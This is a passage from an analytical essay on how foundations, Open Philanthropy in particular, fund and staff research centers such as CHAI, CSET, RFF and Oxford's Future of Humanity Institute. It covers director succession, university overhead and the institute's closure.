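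When Ford finally withdrew, it offered a last grant on condition that RFF join the Brookings Institution, a larger Washington think tank. RFF's board wanted to stay independent and persuaded Ford to give the same sum to RFF directly, provided that the institute could secure a large enough endowment. Other donors helped. In December 1978 the Mellon Foundation set aside $2.5 million, also with conditions, "to sustain RFF as an independent national center", according to the foundation's *Resources for the Future, Inc*.

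RFF kept its independence, but after 25 years of work it had to choose between a merger and an urgent search for new donors. White says that Ford was withdrawing from organizations of this kind in general, and does not suggest that it had found fault with the research. A center can therefore do what its founder asked and still lose its funding when the founder's priorities change.

### Sloan: cognitive science without a flagship center

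The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation helped build cognitive science, the joint study of the mind by psychologists, linguists, computer scientists and others, by funding many universities at once. The field already had at least one center. In *The cognitive revolution*, Miller (2003) describes how he and Jerome Bruner created Harvard's Center for Cognitive Studies in 1960. The center was largely Bruner's existing group, the Cognition Project, under a new name. The Carnegie Corporation gave Bruner a grant, and the dean found them space. Harvard and Carnegie were also the university and foundation in the Russian case, but this time the idea came from professors who already had a group at work.

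Sloan became interested in 1976, after a successful neuroscience program. Two of its vice-presidents wanted to bridge the gap between brain and mind and settled on the name "cognitive science". By Miller's recollection, a Sloan staff member, Kenneth Klivington, had been talking to Marvin Minsky and others at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and was considering recommending an investment in artificial intelligence. Miller, who stood to benefit from the program, argued "shamelessly" against this, saying that the money would go on computers and that AI was only part of a larger movement involving at least six disciplines. Critics had been saying that Sloan had become part of MIT's endowment, so the foundation was glad to hear a case for spreading its money, and Miller's argument changed the program before it began.

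Sloan then asked a committee to report on the state of the field in 1978 and recommend what to do. The committee met once, in Kansas City. After some hours the members grew unwilling to judge one another's disciplines, so each summarized their own. Miller and two other editors "patched together" the result. Its one diagram placed the six disciplines at the corners of a hexagon and connected those that already had a joint line of research, which were eleven of the fifteen possible pairs. Sloan had another committee review the report and accepted it, but it remained unpublished.

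The Sloan Foundation made grants to several universities on condition that they use the money to get the disciplines talking to one another. Seminars and symposia thrived for several years. One of the smaller grants went to Michael Gazzaniga at Cornell's medical school, who used it to start what became cognitive neuroscience. Sloan did not follow up the program, but the McDonnell Foundation began planning one in cognitive neuroscience under a president who took office in 1986. It turned to Miller for help, as that president recalled in the Association for Psychological Science's *Remembering George A. Miller*.

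Some veterans of the Sloan program doubt that it succeeded, or that a single cognitive science exists. Miller prefers the plural, "cognitive sciences". He had reasons to think well of the program, but his own evidence suggests that its success was modest. The money made scholars familiar with neighboring disciplines, and a small grant produced the clearest success. A funder that had put all its money into one center could easily have missed that success.

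### Why successes cannot show that centers work

The argument from history draws its cases from fields that had succeeded, which weakens it. Muehlhauser looked for candidates in Open Philanthropy's earlier work on the history of philanthropy, a published almanac of American philanthropy, and his own and his colleagues' knowledge. The earlier work included a review of a casebook covering what Open Philanthropy described as "100 of the highest-achieving foundation initiatives" since 1900. He then favored fields that had good written histories, which skews the selection further toward success because few people write histories of institutes that soon closed.

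Even if almost every successful field had a center, a funder deciding whether to pay for one would still need to know how often fields with centers succeed and whether they do better than fields without them. Suppose that 20 of 100 attempts to build a field succeeded, and that 18 of those 20 had a center. If 72 of the 80 failures also had centers, then the success rate was 20 percent both with a center (18 of 90) and without one (2 of 10), so the centers made no difference. If only 8 of the failures had centers, the success rates would be 69 percent with a center (18 of 26) and 3 percent without (2 of 74). These numbers are invented, but a historian who looked only at the 20 successes could not tell the two cases apart.

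Muehlhauser did include two fields that stayed small, cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them) and molecular nanotechnology (a proposal to build objects atom by atom). Apart from doubts about feasibility, his tentative explanation was that advocates courted popular attention before they had done much technical work and disparaged scientists in neighboring fields, who then shut them out. This is useful advice for anyone building a field, and arguably an argument for backing a professor with Russell's reputation. But it compares styles of advocacy, so it doesn't help fill in the missing numbers. For the calculation, he would have needed fields where a foundation paid for a university center and little came of it.

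The centers founded by Rockefeller, Carnegie and Ford are also a biased sample, because the ones known today are those that lasted or left records. The surviving centers and their donors also wrote some of the history. For example, Carnegie Corporation's *Throwback Thursday* (2015) credits the Russian center with informing the United States about the Soviet Union "prior to the existence of the CIA". But Congress created the CIA in 1947, the year before the center opened, and the agency was soon sending the center more requests than the center could handle.

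Even a complete list of failures would not show how much centers helped their fields grow, because foundations tend to choose subjects that already have able people and some momentum. Such subjects would probably have grown anyway. Scandals and court cases had already drawn attention to bioethics, and law and economics already had Manne. Successful fields also usually received several kinds of support at once, so it is difficult to credit any one of them.

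The fairest test available to a historian would be to follow every center that one foundation paid for over some period, including the ones that closed. Olin's programs at eight universities in four years would be a good place to start. Open Philanthropy has paid outside historians for further case studies, and its list includes the Pugwash conferences on science and world affairs and philanthropy's role in nuclear nonproliferation. These studies add depth, but more studies of single well-known efforts cannot correct the selection bias.

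### What the cases can still show

Some conclusions don't depend on how the cases were chosen, because one counterexample is enough to disprove a general rule. The Russian Research Center shows that a center can last even if its first director is not a specialist. The Sloan program shows that a funder can encourage a field without choosing a single institution to house it.

Even the surviving centers ran into trouble. Yale's institute lost its host after 16 years, RFF lost its main donor after about 25, and the Russian center took on government work that crowded out its own research within two years. These are among the centers that people remember, and some were very successful. Forgotten centers probably had such problems at least as often, so a funder founding a new center should expect them.

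Comparisons within a case are better evidence than success alone, because more of the circumstances stay the same. New medical technology raised the same moral questions in the United States and Europe, but the medical profession's retreat from ethics and the rise of bioethics were both American. This suggests that centers matter most where an older authority has left a gap.

Muehlhauser took another such comparison from the political scientist Steven Teles's history of the conservative legal movement. The movement's donors first funded public-interest law firms that were organized by region and had close ties to local businesses. These firms achieved little. In 1980 Michael Horowitz criticized almost all of their work in a report for the Scaife Foundation, and many of the donors changed course. The firms they funded next specialized in particular issues and won important Supreme Court cases.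 The donors' aims had barely changed, so the new design probably explains much of the improvement, although the courts had also changed by then.

One lesson Teles drew that applies to CHAI and CSET is that successful patrons made many different bets, trusted the people behind them and learned from the results, instead of relying on a grand plan or strict measurement. Open Philanthropy's willingness to back one person on limited evidence fits this approach. Its $55 million commitment to a single new think tank, CSET, fits less well, although it made many other grants in the same years.

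Teles also warned against copying the movement's organizations, which he thought would be the most serious mistake anyone could make in learning from it. They worked because they responded to particular weaknesses, and a different movement has different ones. Open Philanthropy's other reasons for the CHAI grant, that it would provide a place to learn about AI safety and give the subject standing within machine learning, address what the study of AI safety lacked in 2016. They are therefore better grounds for founding a center than the number of earlier fields that had one.

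## Choosing a founding director

Neither CHAI nor CSET had any results to show when Open Philanthropy agreed to pay for it, so the funder mostly had to judge the person who would run it. The argument for founding a center in this way has three premises:

- A new center's quality depends mostly on its leader.
- A funder can recognize the right leader before the center exists.
- The leader will stay, or the center will survive the departure.

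The argument depends on all of these assumptions. If a funder is right that leadership matters but judges people badly, it will end up with a poor center. Even if it chooses well, it could lose the director after two years and be left paying for an organization it would not have founded.

### How much depends on the leader

In its case for CSET, Open Philanthropy wrote that it considered leadership "even more important than usual" for a new organization. An established think tank has a reputation, experienced staff and review practices that maintain the standard of its work even under a mediocre director. A new one depends on its director for its reputation, and the director also hires the first staff and decides what counts as good work. Matheny had recruited CSET's founding team before the launch, and Toner has said that the chance to work with him was part of what attracted her.

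Such early choices can outlast the person who made them. Matheny's founding team included a director of data science, Murdick. More than four years after Matheny left, Toner called the data team "unique in the think tank world" and said that its data powers the center's analysis (ChinaTalk, *Helen Toner Takes the Reins at CSET*, 2025).

CSET shows little sign of having become noticeably better or worse after Matheny left, as it should have if quality depended mostly on whoever was in charge. It had about 50 staff in 2025, up from about 30 when Toner described it in 2019, although size mostly reflects funding. Jordan Schneider, who runs ChinaTalk, a publication on China and technology, told Toner that he had given CSET his only "Think Tank of the Year" award in 2022, when Murdick was in charge. An informal prize from an admirer is weak evidence, but it is an outside opinion of the center after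 its founder had left.

CHAI offers no such comparison because it has never changed directors. Russell's job also differed from Matheny's. He brought together professors who already had posts and research programs, so a weak director would not have ruined their work. But AI safety was a marginal subject in 2016, and fewer of them might have joined the center without a director of his standing.

The leader therefore seems to matter most in the first years, while the center is choosing its people and methods. Founding grants cover those years, so a funder has good reason to choose the first director carefully, but less reason to make later grants depend on that person staying.

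### What Open Philanthropy saw in Russell and Matheny

Open Philanthropy wrote that Russell seemed more focused on reducing the risks of advanced AI, "particularly the specific risks we are most focused on", than any comparably senior, mainstream academic it knew of. It also considered him an effective communicator with a good reputation throughout the field. Both his focus and his standing mattered because Open Philanthropy wanted the center to give AI safety a secure place within machine learning, which a little-known researcher with the same concerns could hardly have done.

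For Matheny, the funder relied more on other people's opinions of him. After several conversations with leaders in defense, intelligence and policymaking, Open Philanthropy concluded that they respected him and found him well informed and credible. It called these conversations "effectively reference checks" and did not name the leaders because they spoke on background. Matheny was also a member of the National Security Commission on AI, which Congress had created in 2018.

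Open Philanthropy gave two more reasons. It thought Matheny was unusually attentive to the risks of new technologies, and it believed he broadly shared its interest in cost-effective ways of doing as much good as possible. As evidence of that interest, it mentioned that he had co-founded New Harvest, a nonprofit that supports research on growing meat from cells, had worked for many years in global health, and had contributed to a World Bank publication on which diseases poor countries should tackle first. It believed he combined these qualities with government experience "to a unique degree". CSET's profile of its former director, *Jason Matheny*, also lists posts at Oxford and Princeton and the founding of two biotechnology companies.

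Matheny's references were the kind of officials CSET meant to advise, so they could say whether they would listen to him. They probably knew less about how he would run a think tank inside a university, though some may have seen him manage IARPA from 2015 to 2018. Because the conversations were private, outsiders cannot tell how many people Open Philanthropy asked or whether any of them had doubts. Russell was easier to assess from outside, since other computer scientists could read his work.

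Matheny's later appointments support Open Philanthropy's opinion of his standing. The White House gave him a senior post, and then RAND, a large nonprofit research organization that advises the US government, made him its president. These appointments are weaker evidence of how well he ran CSET. The evidence on CHAI is less independent, because half of Open Philanthropy's two-year forecast for the center depended on whether at least one of the funder's own technical advisers thought the center had a reasonably good reputation.

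Two directors are also too few to show how well a funder chooses. A fair assessment would have to include the founders Open Philanthropy backed without much result and the people it considered and turned down.

### Matheny's departure

Open Philanthropy had warned in 2019 that if Matheny left, it "would need to reconsider our support" for CSET's plans, as well as whether it still agreed with them. His departure was always a serious possibility. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a founding director has a 15 percent chance of leaving in any given year. The chance of staying through a five-year grant is then about 44 percent, and through ten years of support about 20 percent. Suppose also that the funder's support succeeds if the director stays, and that a center has a 70 percent chance of doing well if the director leaves. The support then succeeds about 83 percent of the time over five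 years and 76 percent over ten. If the center's chance of doing well without the director is only 30 percent, those figures fall to 61 and 44 percent. The longer a funder means to support a center, the more its success depends on whether the center can do without its founding director.

The qualities that made Matheny an attractive choice perhaps also made him more likely to leave than most directors, since a new administration looks for people who understand technology and whom security officials already trust. On March 8, 2021, a little over two years after the launch, CSET announced on Twitter that he was joining the Biden White House, as Nextgov's *Biden's Latest Tech Appointments* (2021) reports. MeriTalk's *Former IARPA Head Lands Three New White House Tech Roles* lists his posts as deputy assistant to Biden for technology and national security, National Security Council coordinator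 for the same area, and deputy director for national security at the White House science office.

Murdick took over, at first as interim director, the title listed in *Dr. Dewey Murdick*, a profile by the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security. His background was similar to Matheny's. According to CSET's *Dewey Murdick*, he had co-founded an office at IARPA that tried to anticipate events, and had been chief analytics officer at the Department of Homeland Security. He came to CSET from the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, the philanthropic organization of Mark Zuckerberg and Priscilla Chan.

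Five months after Matheny left, Open Philanthropy recommended another $38,920,000 for the center over three years (Good Ventures, *Center for Security and Emerging Technology — General Support (August 2021)*). It had named Matheny as the center's leader in its description of the $8 million grant of January 2021, which Good Ventures also published. In describing the new grant, Open Philanthropy named no director and did not mention the change, saying only that the money would add to its original support, particularly for work on security and AI.

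Open Philanthropy has published no account of how it reconsidered, but the size of the grant shows what it decided. It may have examined the center closely under Murdick and been satisfied, or it may have given the 2019 warning less weight in practice than the published wording suggested. It had also already praised the new director, naming Murdick first when it commended Matheny's founding team in 2019.

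Murdick saw the new grant as a judgment on the center's work. In The Hoya's *CSET Receives $42 Million Grant, Set to Self-Fund Through 2025*, he called the founding grant "basically a risk" and the new money "validation funding". (The student newspaper's total is somewhat higher than the funder's.) Tessa Baker, the center's director of operations, said the grant depended on Open Philanthropy's trust that CSET would pursue the mission in its grant agreements. Both had an interest in presenting the grant this way, but neither attributed the funder's confidence to one person, as Open Philanthropy had partly done in 2019.

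### The gift to RAND

Matheny left the White House in June 2022 and became president of RAND the next month. Open Philanthropy later gave RAND $5.5 million to spend at his discretion, rather than as ordinary general support. Matheny used the gift to start a training program in technology policy and a fund for research on emerging technology and security, the purposes listed in Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research*.

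Open Philanthropy said that it was impressed by Matheny's work at IARPA, at CSET and in the White House, and that RAND was well placed to use the money. Luke Muehlhauser, who had investigated the founding grant to CSET and the August 2021 grant, recommended the gift.

The sum was a tenth of CSET's founding grant and almost the same as CHAI's, but this time the funder could back the same person inside an organization that already had staff, a reputation and clients, so it did not need to create a center. The purposes also overlapped with CSET's 2019 goals, which included writing analysis for policymakers and preparing staff and students for important policy jobs.

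Open Philanthropy's support for Matheny still served its aims after he left CSET, because he continued to do work it wanted done. It also continued to fund the center. CSET was in a less comfortable position, because RAND, a much larger organization, was now doing similar work. Toner told ChinaTalk that RAND has a "huge" effort on emerging technology and national security, which she saw as proof that CSET's model works but also as competition. She did not connect that effort with Matheny or with Open Philanthropy's money, so it is unclear how much either contributed.

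A funder can therefore be content if the director it backed leaves to do useful work elsewhere, but Georgetown and CSET's staff needed the center itself to last.

### From Murdick to Toner

CSET changed directors for the second time in September 2025. According to CSET (2025), Murdick had led the center for nearly five years, more than twice as long as Matheny. Toner had overseen the center's strategy and research grants, and had also served on the board of the AI company OpenAI. In CSET's announcement, Hellman, the dean of the School of Foreign Service, said Toner had been "instrumental in building CSET from the ground up".

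CSET was slow to make Toner's appointment permanent, most likely doing so between late April and August 2026. It still called her interim executive director in its *Annual Report 2025* (2026) and when she testified before the Senate Judiciary Committee on April 22, 2026. By August, her CSET staff page and CSET's entry for her on another Georgetown website both gave her title as executive director. CSET had sometimes omitted "interim" while she held the post temporarily, so the shorter title alone is not conclusive, but its use in both profiles makes a permanent appointment more likely.

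Toner told CSET in a question-and-answer piece on taking over that the center's mission would remain the same. She and a new director of analysis, Cara LaPointe, did use the change of leadership for a strategic review, she wrote in the annual report. The resulting priorities were the American and Chinese technology industries, the responsible use of AI in national security, a project to extract usable data from the world's scientific papers, and the security and governance of the most advanced AI systems. In October 2025, CSET launched a six-member advisory board, including Alan Estevez, a former under secretary of commerce.

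In 2019, Open Philanthropy praised both of Matheny's eventual successors by name as members of his founding team. A center with dozens of staff can promote from within, and CSET has done so twice. Each time it first appointed an interim director, which suggests that it had not chosen a permanent successor in advance. Whether Open Philanthropy had any say in either appointment is not public.

### Ten years under Russell

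CHAI has had the same director, Stuart Russell, since it opened in 2016. *Stuart Russell*, a profile published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, lists him as director of both CHAI and Berkeley's Kavli Center for Ethics, Science, and the Public. He runs CHAI with an executive director, Mark Nitzberg. According to *Mark Nitzberg*, a profile on the website of the AI safety organization FAR.AI, Nitzberg previously worked at Bell Laboratories, Microsoft and Amazon and built companies that apply AI in fields such as health care and education.

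Both men also lead the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI. Nitzberg is its interim executive director, and NDTV (2026), an Indian broadcaster, identified Russell as its president in February 2026. CHAI therefore shares its leaders' attention with the association, and could lose both men at once if the association grew enough to need them full-time.

Someone else could in principle take over CHAI, since some of Russell's original collaborators were also Berkeley professors. But CHAI appears to have no public succession plan. Open Philanthropy listed Matheny's possible departure among its concerns in 2019, but it had not listed Russell's in 2016.

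The difference makes sense given the jobs the two men held. A tenured professor can direct a center for decades while keeping the professorship, and governments and think tanks rarely recruit one away permanently. Open Philanthropy could reasonably expect Russell to stay, while a director with Matheny's career might leave within one presidential term.

CSET has kept going through two changes of director. Russell has led CHAI for ten years, so nobody outside the center can say whether it would still attract students and donors without him.

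### A small circle of people

Choosing directors this way can limit the field to a small group of people who already share the donor's outlook. Open Philanthropy described Russell's concerns as especially close to its own, and it valued Matheny partly for his interest in cost-effective good. Toner had worked for the funder before joining CSET. Muehlhauser handled grants to CSET and recommended the gift to Matheny at RAND. None of this is improper, but capable people whom the funder's staff never meet have no way to apply. And if the donor has misjudged the danger, a director chosen for making the same judgment is unlikely to notice the mistake.

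The natural reply is that Open Philanthropy considered shared concern a qualification. A donor that wants to reduce a particular risk cannot sensibly hire someone who thinks the risk is imaginary, and in 2016 few senior academics took AI risk seriously. Open Philanthropy also asked for few reports and left most decisions to its grantees, so it had reason to want directors who shared its aims and would make much the same choices without supervision.

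This reply works well for Russell's concern about AI and Matheny's attention to the risks of new technologies, because both bear directly on the job. It works less well for Matheny's interest in doing good cost-effectively. That interest may have been some evidence of how he would spend $55 million without close supervision. But someone could give officials excellent advice on AI and security without sharing it, and a funder that insisted on it would rule out most of the experienced people in Washington.

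The circle of people involved was also wider than the choice of founders suggests. The people who vouched for Matheny came from defense, intelligence and policymaking. Apart from Toner, the team members whom Open Philanthropy described in 2019 had mostly worked in government, universities and consulting. Murdick, CSET's longest-serving leader, had no published connection to the funder. Toner had been at CSET for six years when she took over, so her colleagues and the dean could judge her on much more than her earlier job.

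A donor and a director may still make the same mistake. The best protection is probably a staff that is free to disagree with both. Toner told CSET that the center has no "house view" and that researchers can hold different positions even on hot-button issues, and she credited Murdick with setting the example. She is a director describing her own organization, but her account suggests that the outlook Open Philanthropy looked for in a founder did not become a requirement for later hires.

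## University centers and freestanding institutes

A donor can fund ten new researchers, but only the center's host, as their legal employer, can give them contracts, so a slow or unwilling host can hold back even a well-funded center. CHAI and CSET both belong to universities, though in different ways, and some groups in the same field are not part of any university.

### Three arrangements

*CHAI Progress Report May 2022* (Russell, 2023) describes CHAI as "embedded" in the Berkeley AI Research Lab. Professors, postdoctoral researchers and doctoral students do most of its research, and many of them would be at Berkeley anyway, so CHAI can grow without much hiring of its own. In the year to April 2023 it added three postdocs, two graduate students and four affiliated faculty members, and its student researchers published 32 papers.

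CSET is a policy center in a professional school, Georgetown's School of Foreign Service. The university provides its legal identity and name, but the center relies on outside organizations for its money, The Hoya reported. It produced more than 120 reports in roughly its first three years. Hellman, the school's dean, told the newspaper that the school existed to study what changes global security, so CSET's subject suited it.

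A freestanding nonprofit has its own board, employs its own staff and receives grants directly. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), which studies how governments and companies should handle AI, has worked this way since it left the University of Oxford in 2021.

### What a university gives a center

Doctoral students are the clearest benefit of being part of a university, because a freestanding institute can hire researchers but usually cannot award them degrees. Four CHAI students finished their doctorates in the year that Russell described and went to the AI company DeepMind, the Berkeley lab, Carnegie Mellon University and FAR.AI, a new safety research organization. For a donor who wants more people working on AI safety, these graduates may matter as much as the papers. CSET has no doctoral program of its own, but more than 70 Georgetown students had worked on its reports by the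 time of its 2021 grant.

A university's name also has value, though it is hard to separate from the reputation of the people who work there. The best evidence is that staff at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) were reluctant to leave the university even during years when it would hardly let them hire anyone.

Being part of a university also makes it easier for a center to work with government. In October 2022 the US National Science Foundation paid for a CHAI workshop on AI systems whose safety can be proved mathematically. It was the center's first government-funded workshop, and its 51 attendees included government representatives and senior researchers from industry.

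Finally, a university already has a payroll, benefits, insurance, accountants and lawyers, so a new center can start hiring as soon as its grant is approved. A new nonprofit has to register, form a board and set up all of this before it can do much research.

### What a university costs

American universities negotiate overhead rates with the federal government. Berkeley's rate for research is 60.5 percent of direct costs under an April 2024 agreement, according to *Contracts & Grants*, a page from the university's Lawrence Hall of Science. The University of California's *UC Facilities and Administrative (F&A, Indirect) Cost Rates* (2025) shows that Berkeley's rate was about 50 percent in the early 2000s. Georgetown charges 56 percent for research on campus and 26 percent off campus under a May 2026 agreement.

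Overhead takes a smaller share of a grant than these rates, because the university charges it as a percentage of direct costs, not of the total. If the rate is *r*, overhead is *r*/(1 + *r*) of the total, so Georgetown's 56 percent rate takes 35.9 percent of a grant.

Foundations usually pay less. Georgetown's standard charge on foundation money is 15 percent, and Coefficient Giving's *Policy on Indirect Costs* allows universities only 10. For the work that CSET's founding grant paid for, Georgetown would collect $7.5 million instead of about $5 million at its own foundation rate, and up to $28 million at the federal rate for campus research. (The federal rate does not apply to some items, such as expensive equipment and tuition, so the true figure would be lower.)

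Georgetown considers exceptions to its usual overhead rates. The University of California "strongly discourages" them, on the grounds that each one takes money from administration and campus buildings, and wants any work that receives one to be critical to its mission. Making a gift instead of a grant does not necessarily avoid a charge. Russell's report says that gifts support CHAI, and UC Berkeley's *Assessment and Distribution of the Campus Philanthropic Allocation and Research Administrative Fee* (2006) provides for a charge to offset part of the cost of raising and administering such money.

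A university center also has to follow its host's hiring rules and pay scales, wait for the host's contracts office, and keep the goodwill of the department or school above it.

| | CHAI at Berkeley | CSET at Georgetown | Freestanding nonprofit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host unit | AI research lab | School of Foreign Service | None |
| Main researchers | Professors, postdocs, doctoral students | Analysts, data specialists, student assistants | Its own staff, often with affiliates elsewhere |
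| Hiring and pay | University rules | University rules | Its own rules |
| Overhead on federal research grants | 60.5% | 56% on campus, 26% off campus | Varies |
| Overhead on foundation grants | Below the full rate only by exception | 15% | Depends on the donor |
| If the main donor leaves | Professors keep their posts | Most posts are at risk | The organization may close |

### The Future of Humanity Institute

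The Future of Humanity Institute shows how serious these drawbacks can become. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded it at Oxford in 2005 to study the long-term prospects of humanity, including existential risks. The entrepreneur James Martin had given the university more than £70 million, its largest donation up to then, and a small part of it paid for the institute's first three years. Bostrom was already a member of the Faculty of Philosophy, so the institute became part of that faculty.

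For its first decade FHI was small and short of money. Anders Sandberg, who joined as a researcher in 2006, writes in the institute's final report, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024), that it had only three salaried researchers besides Bostrom in the early years. They took on some less relevant projects to pay the bills and tried to write papers that other academics would recognize. Funding became much easier to get after Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought wide attention to the dangers of advanced AI. Open Philanthropy gave £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018, then the largest donation in the faculty's history. At its peak, just before the pandemic, the institute had around 40 staff.

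Much of the £13.3 million grant was never spent. Sandberg blames the faculty's limited capacity to handle hiring and the freezes it later imposed. The low overhead that philanthropists pay may have contributed, though neither side has said so. If Open Philanthropy's 10 percent limit applied to the grant, Oxford received at most about £1.2 million to administer it.

The institute and the faculty also wanted different things, according to *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* by the journalist Tom Ough, who interviewed Bostrom and many of his former staff after the closure. In his account, the faculty valued peer-reviewed papers in prestigious journals and hired philosophers for long careers in teaching, while FHI valued unusual ideas that might affect the world and wanted to hire quickly from any discipline. Sandberg adds that senior researchers from other subjects were nearly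 impossible to appoint.

Small transactions took a great deal of work. One administrator invented a joke unit, "the Oxford", equal to the effort of reading and writing 308 emails, the number it took to get a small grant into FHI's account after the funder and the university had both approved it. A more serious loss came early in the pandemic, when Jan Kulveit, an FHI researcher who had led a project to forecast the spread of COVID-19, wanted to extend it to the whole world. Philanthropists offered the money, but because it would have paid for outside software engineers, the university found the grant too difficult to accept, and the expansion did not happen.

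FHI was also difficult for the university to work with. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a former administrator there, wrote that during his time it "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". Staff used Gmail instead of the university's system, traveled without risk assessments, and once forgot to cancel a SIM card they had bought for a guest, which left the faculty paying the bill. Bostrom spent little time on relations with the faculty. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who ran the institute's program for young researchers, resigned in August 2021 with a letter that praised Bostrom's ideas but said he delegated badly and had put his own research ahead of the institute's relationship with Oxford. The letter reached the faculty, and Bostrom thought it set FHI back by about a year. Sandberg also concedes that the institute put too little effort into university politics.

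In 2020 the faculty froze FHI's hiring and fundraising. Ough reports that FHI occasionally negotiated exceptions, but researchers left and it could seldom replace them. Every former staff member he spoke to believed the purpose was to throttle the institute. FHI asked Open Philanthropy, its largest donor, to make the case for more autonomy to Oxford's vice-chancellor, the head of the university. According to FHI's staff, the approach was badly received.

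In January 2023, a critic found a 1996 email in which Bostrom wrote that Black people were less intelligent than white people and quoted a racial slur. Bostrom published the email with an apology. The university suspended him, investigated, and barred him from contacting his colleagues. Meanwhile, it would discuss the institute's future only with him, as its director. In August it told him that it did not consider him a racist and that it accepted his apology as sincere.

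Senior staff had meanwhile considered hiring a chief executive to run the institute, moving it to one of Oxford's colleges or to the physics faculty, or leaving the university, but none of these plans worked. In late 2023 the faculty decided not to renew the remaining contracts. Lewis Hammond, one of the researchers, learned of the decision in March 2024 from an IT worker who wanted him to return his computer. Oxford closed the institute on April 16.

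In its closing statement, the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) blamed "increasing administrative headwinds" within the faculty. Oxford's only public explanation was that it regularly considers the best structures for its research and had decided, after doing so, to close the institute. It acknowledged FHI's "important contribution" and said that researchers elsewhere in the university would probably continue the work. Ough sent the university detailed questions and received the same statement. Chris Timpson, who had become chair of the faculty in 2018, declined to comment. In an account that Oxford has not contradicted, Bostrom told Ough that the university had privately said it was closing FHI because it lacked the operational capacity to manage it, and had denied that the email played any part.

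The freeze supports that denial to some extent, since it began more than two years before the email came to light. It is harder to tell whether the faculty was hostile or simply unable to run an unusual institute, because nearly all the detail comes from FHI's side. But the faculty did not object to donors' institutes in general. The Institute for Ethics in AI, another part of the same faculty, opened in 2021, during the FHI freeze, with money from the financier Stephen Schwarzman (*About the Institute*). The Global Priorities Institute, which studied similarly large questions in a more conventional academic style, was also still there when Ough's article appeared in November 2024. FHI's habits and methods therefore seem a more likely cause than its subject or its private money.

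FHI's short contracts also made the institute easy to close, because the faculty could let them run out. Sandberg recommends contracts of two or three years, because a university can hardly ever dismiss anyone, and says that perhaps 30 percent of those hired received an offer to stay on.

### GovAI leaves Oxford

GovAI began as a research group at Yale in 2016, became a program at FHI the next year and was renamed a center in 2018. It grew into FHI's largest team under its director, Allan Dafoe, an associate professor at Oxford. In 2021 DeepMind, owned by Google's parent company, offered Dafoe a senior post.

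GovAI announced that Oxford would not let Dafoe keep his university post while taking the job he had been offered, and that its status as an Oxford center depended on his holding that post. It chose to become a nonprofit instead. It had considered this before, because a nonprofit would have much lower administrative overhead and more freedom to expand, and most of its members already worked at other universities, companies and think tanks. Sandberg more bluntly describes the departure as an escape from the philosophy faculty's restrictions. The accounts are compatible if Dafoe's offer decided the timing and Oxford's rules had already made leaving attractive. The university's position is known mainly from GovAI's announcement, which gives no reason for the refusal.

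Oxford may have had a good reason. GovAI's research agenda included the question of when governments should take control of AI companies, and Dafoe was about to join one of those companies. A commenter on the announcement immediately pointed out the conflict of interest. GovAI replied that its policy was still undecided, but that people from industry would not hold a majority on its board and anyone with a clear conflict would stay out of the relevant decision. When it relaunched, it published a fuller policy and said it was not accepting money from private companies. By then Ben Garfinkel was acting director and Dafoe was president, advising the organization and collaborating on research.

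The break was only partial. After the relaunch, GovAI worked in the same Oxford building as FHI, and Garfinkel was still an FHI research fellow. GovAI could now hire for itself, but it still relied on the same main donor for most of its money. *Centre for the Governance of AI*, an entry on the effective altruism discussion site EA Forum, lists nearly $3 million from Open Philanthropy by July 2022 and about $770,000 from two other funders.

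GovAI was also better placed than its parent, FHI, to leave Oxford. Most of its members did not depend on the university for their jobs, and AI governance was attracting donors. FHI had a broader set of researchers, some of whom wanted to stay at Oxford. It had closed by three years after the split, when GovAI was still operating.

### Hybrids

Some groups combine a university's advantages with a nonprofit's freedom. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative is a nonprofit that buys services for university research groups. If a group needs a programmer for six months, such a nonprofit can pay for one without the university having to create a post. This would have suited Kulveit's forecasting project, which had money and engineers available but a university that could not easily handle the contract. Coefficient Giving's rules also give universities little reason to handle such contracts, since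 universities may not charge overhead on money they pass to subcontractors. But researchers who use a nonprofit this way depend on two organizations, and the university has no duty to replace the help if the nonprofit runs out of money.

FAR.AI shows another division of labor, in which a university trains researchers and an independent organization employs them. Adam Gleave, one of FAR.AI's founders, completed his doctorate at CHAI. He, Russell and others wrote research showing that a simple strategy could beat Go programs that play better than any human, a result Russell uses as an example of how deep learning systems can fail. Graduates can now continue such work without finding a faculty post or joining an AI company, and CHAI does not need a permanent job for everyone it trains.

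RAND, an established policy institute, hosts the Center on AI, Security, and Technology (CAST), which studies technologies such as AI and biotechnology and recommends policies to protect global security. CAST's director, Sella Nevo, previously led a Google team that used machine learning to forecast floods. In RAND's *Safeguarding the Future in the AI Era* (2026), he says the center combines technical knowledge with credibility among national security officials. Its staff have advised the US government and AI companies on building data centers that could withstand attacks by the most capable states. They have also worked with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, on testing the risks of the most advanced models.

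Nevo is describing his own center, but RAND's long record of advising the government plausibly helped it gain access to officials. Open Philanthropy made a similar judgment about RAND when it made a gift for Matheny to spend there. Unlike a philosophy faculty, a policy institute also values reports to officials, so its managers are less likely to find a center like CAST strange. CAST still has a host with its own priorities, which a new president or a shortage of money could change.

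### Protection and control

People who favor universities argue that they protect a center from its donor. A professor with tenure cannot easily be dismissed because a foundation dislikes a finding, and a university has its own reputation to defend. Oxford did resist Open Philanthropy, which had made the largest gift in the philosophy faculty's history but could not win more autonomy for FHI. But the donor and the researchers wanted the same thing in that dispute, so Oxford was not protecting the researchers from the donor. None of the cases here tests the argument, because in none did a donor press a center to change its research and the university refuse.

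The protection also depends on a person's job. Russell would keep his professorship if Coefficient Giving stopped funding CHAI. Georgetown legally employs CSET's analysts, but outside funders pay for their positions, and the university has not publicly promised to replace that funding.

Oxford's refusal to let Dafoe hold two jobs is the best example of a university rule that may have protected independence, in this case from a company. GovAI wrote its own rules after leaving Oxford, and they may work well, but it is harder for a small organization to police its own leaders than for a university to make a professor choose between two jobs.

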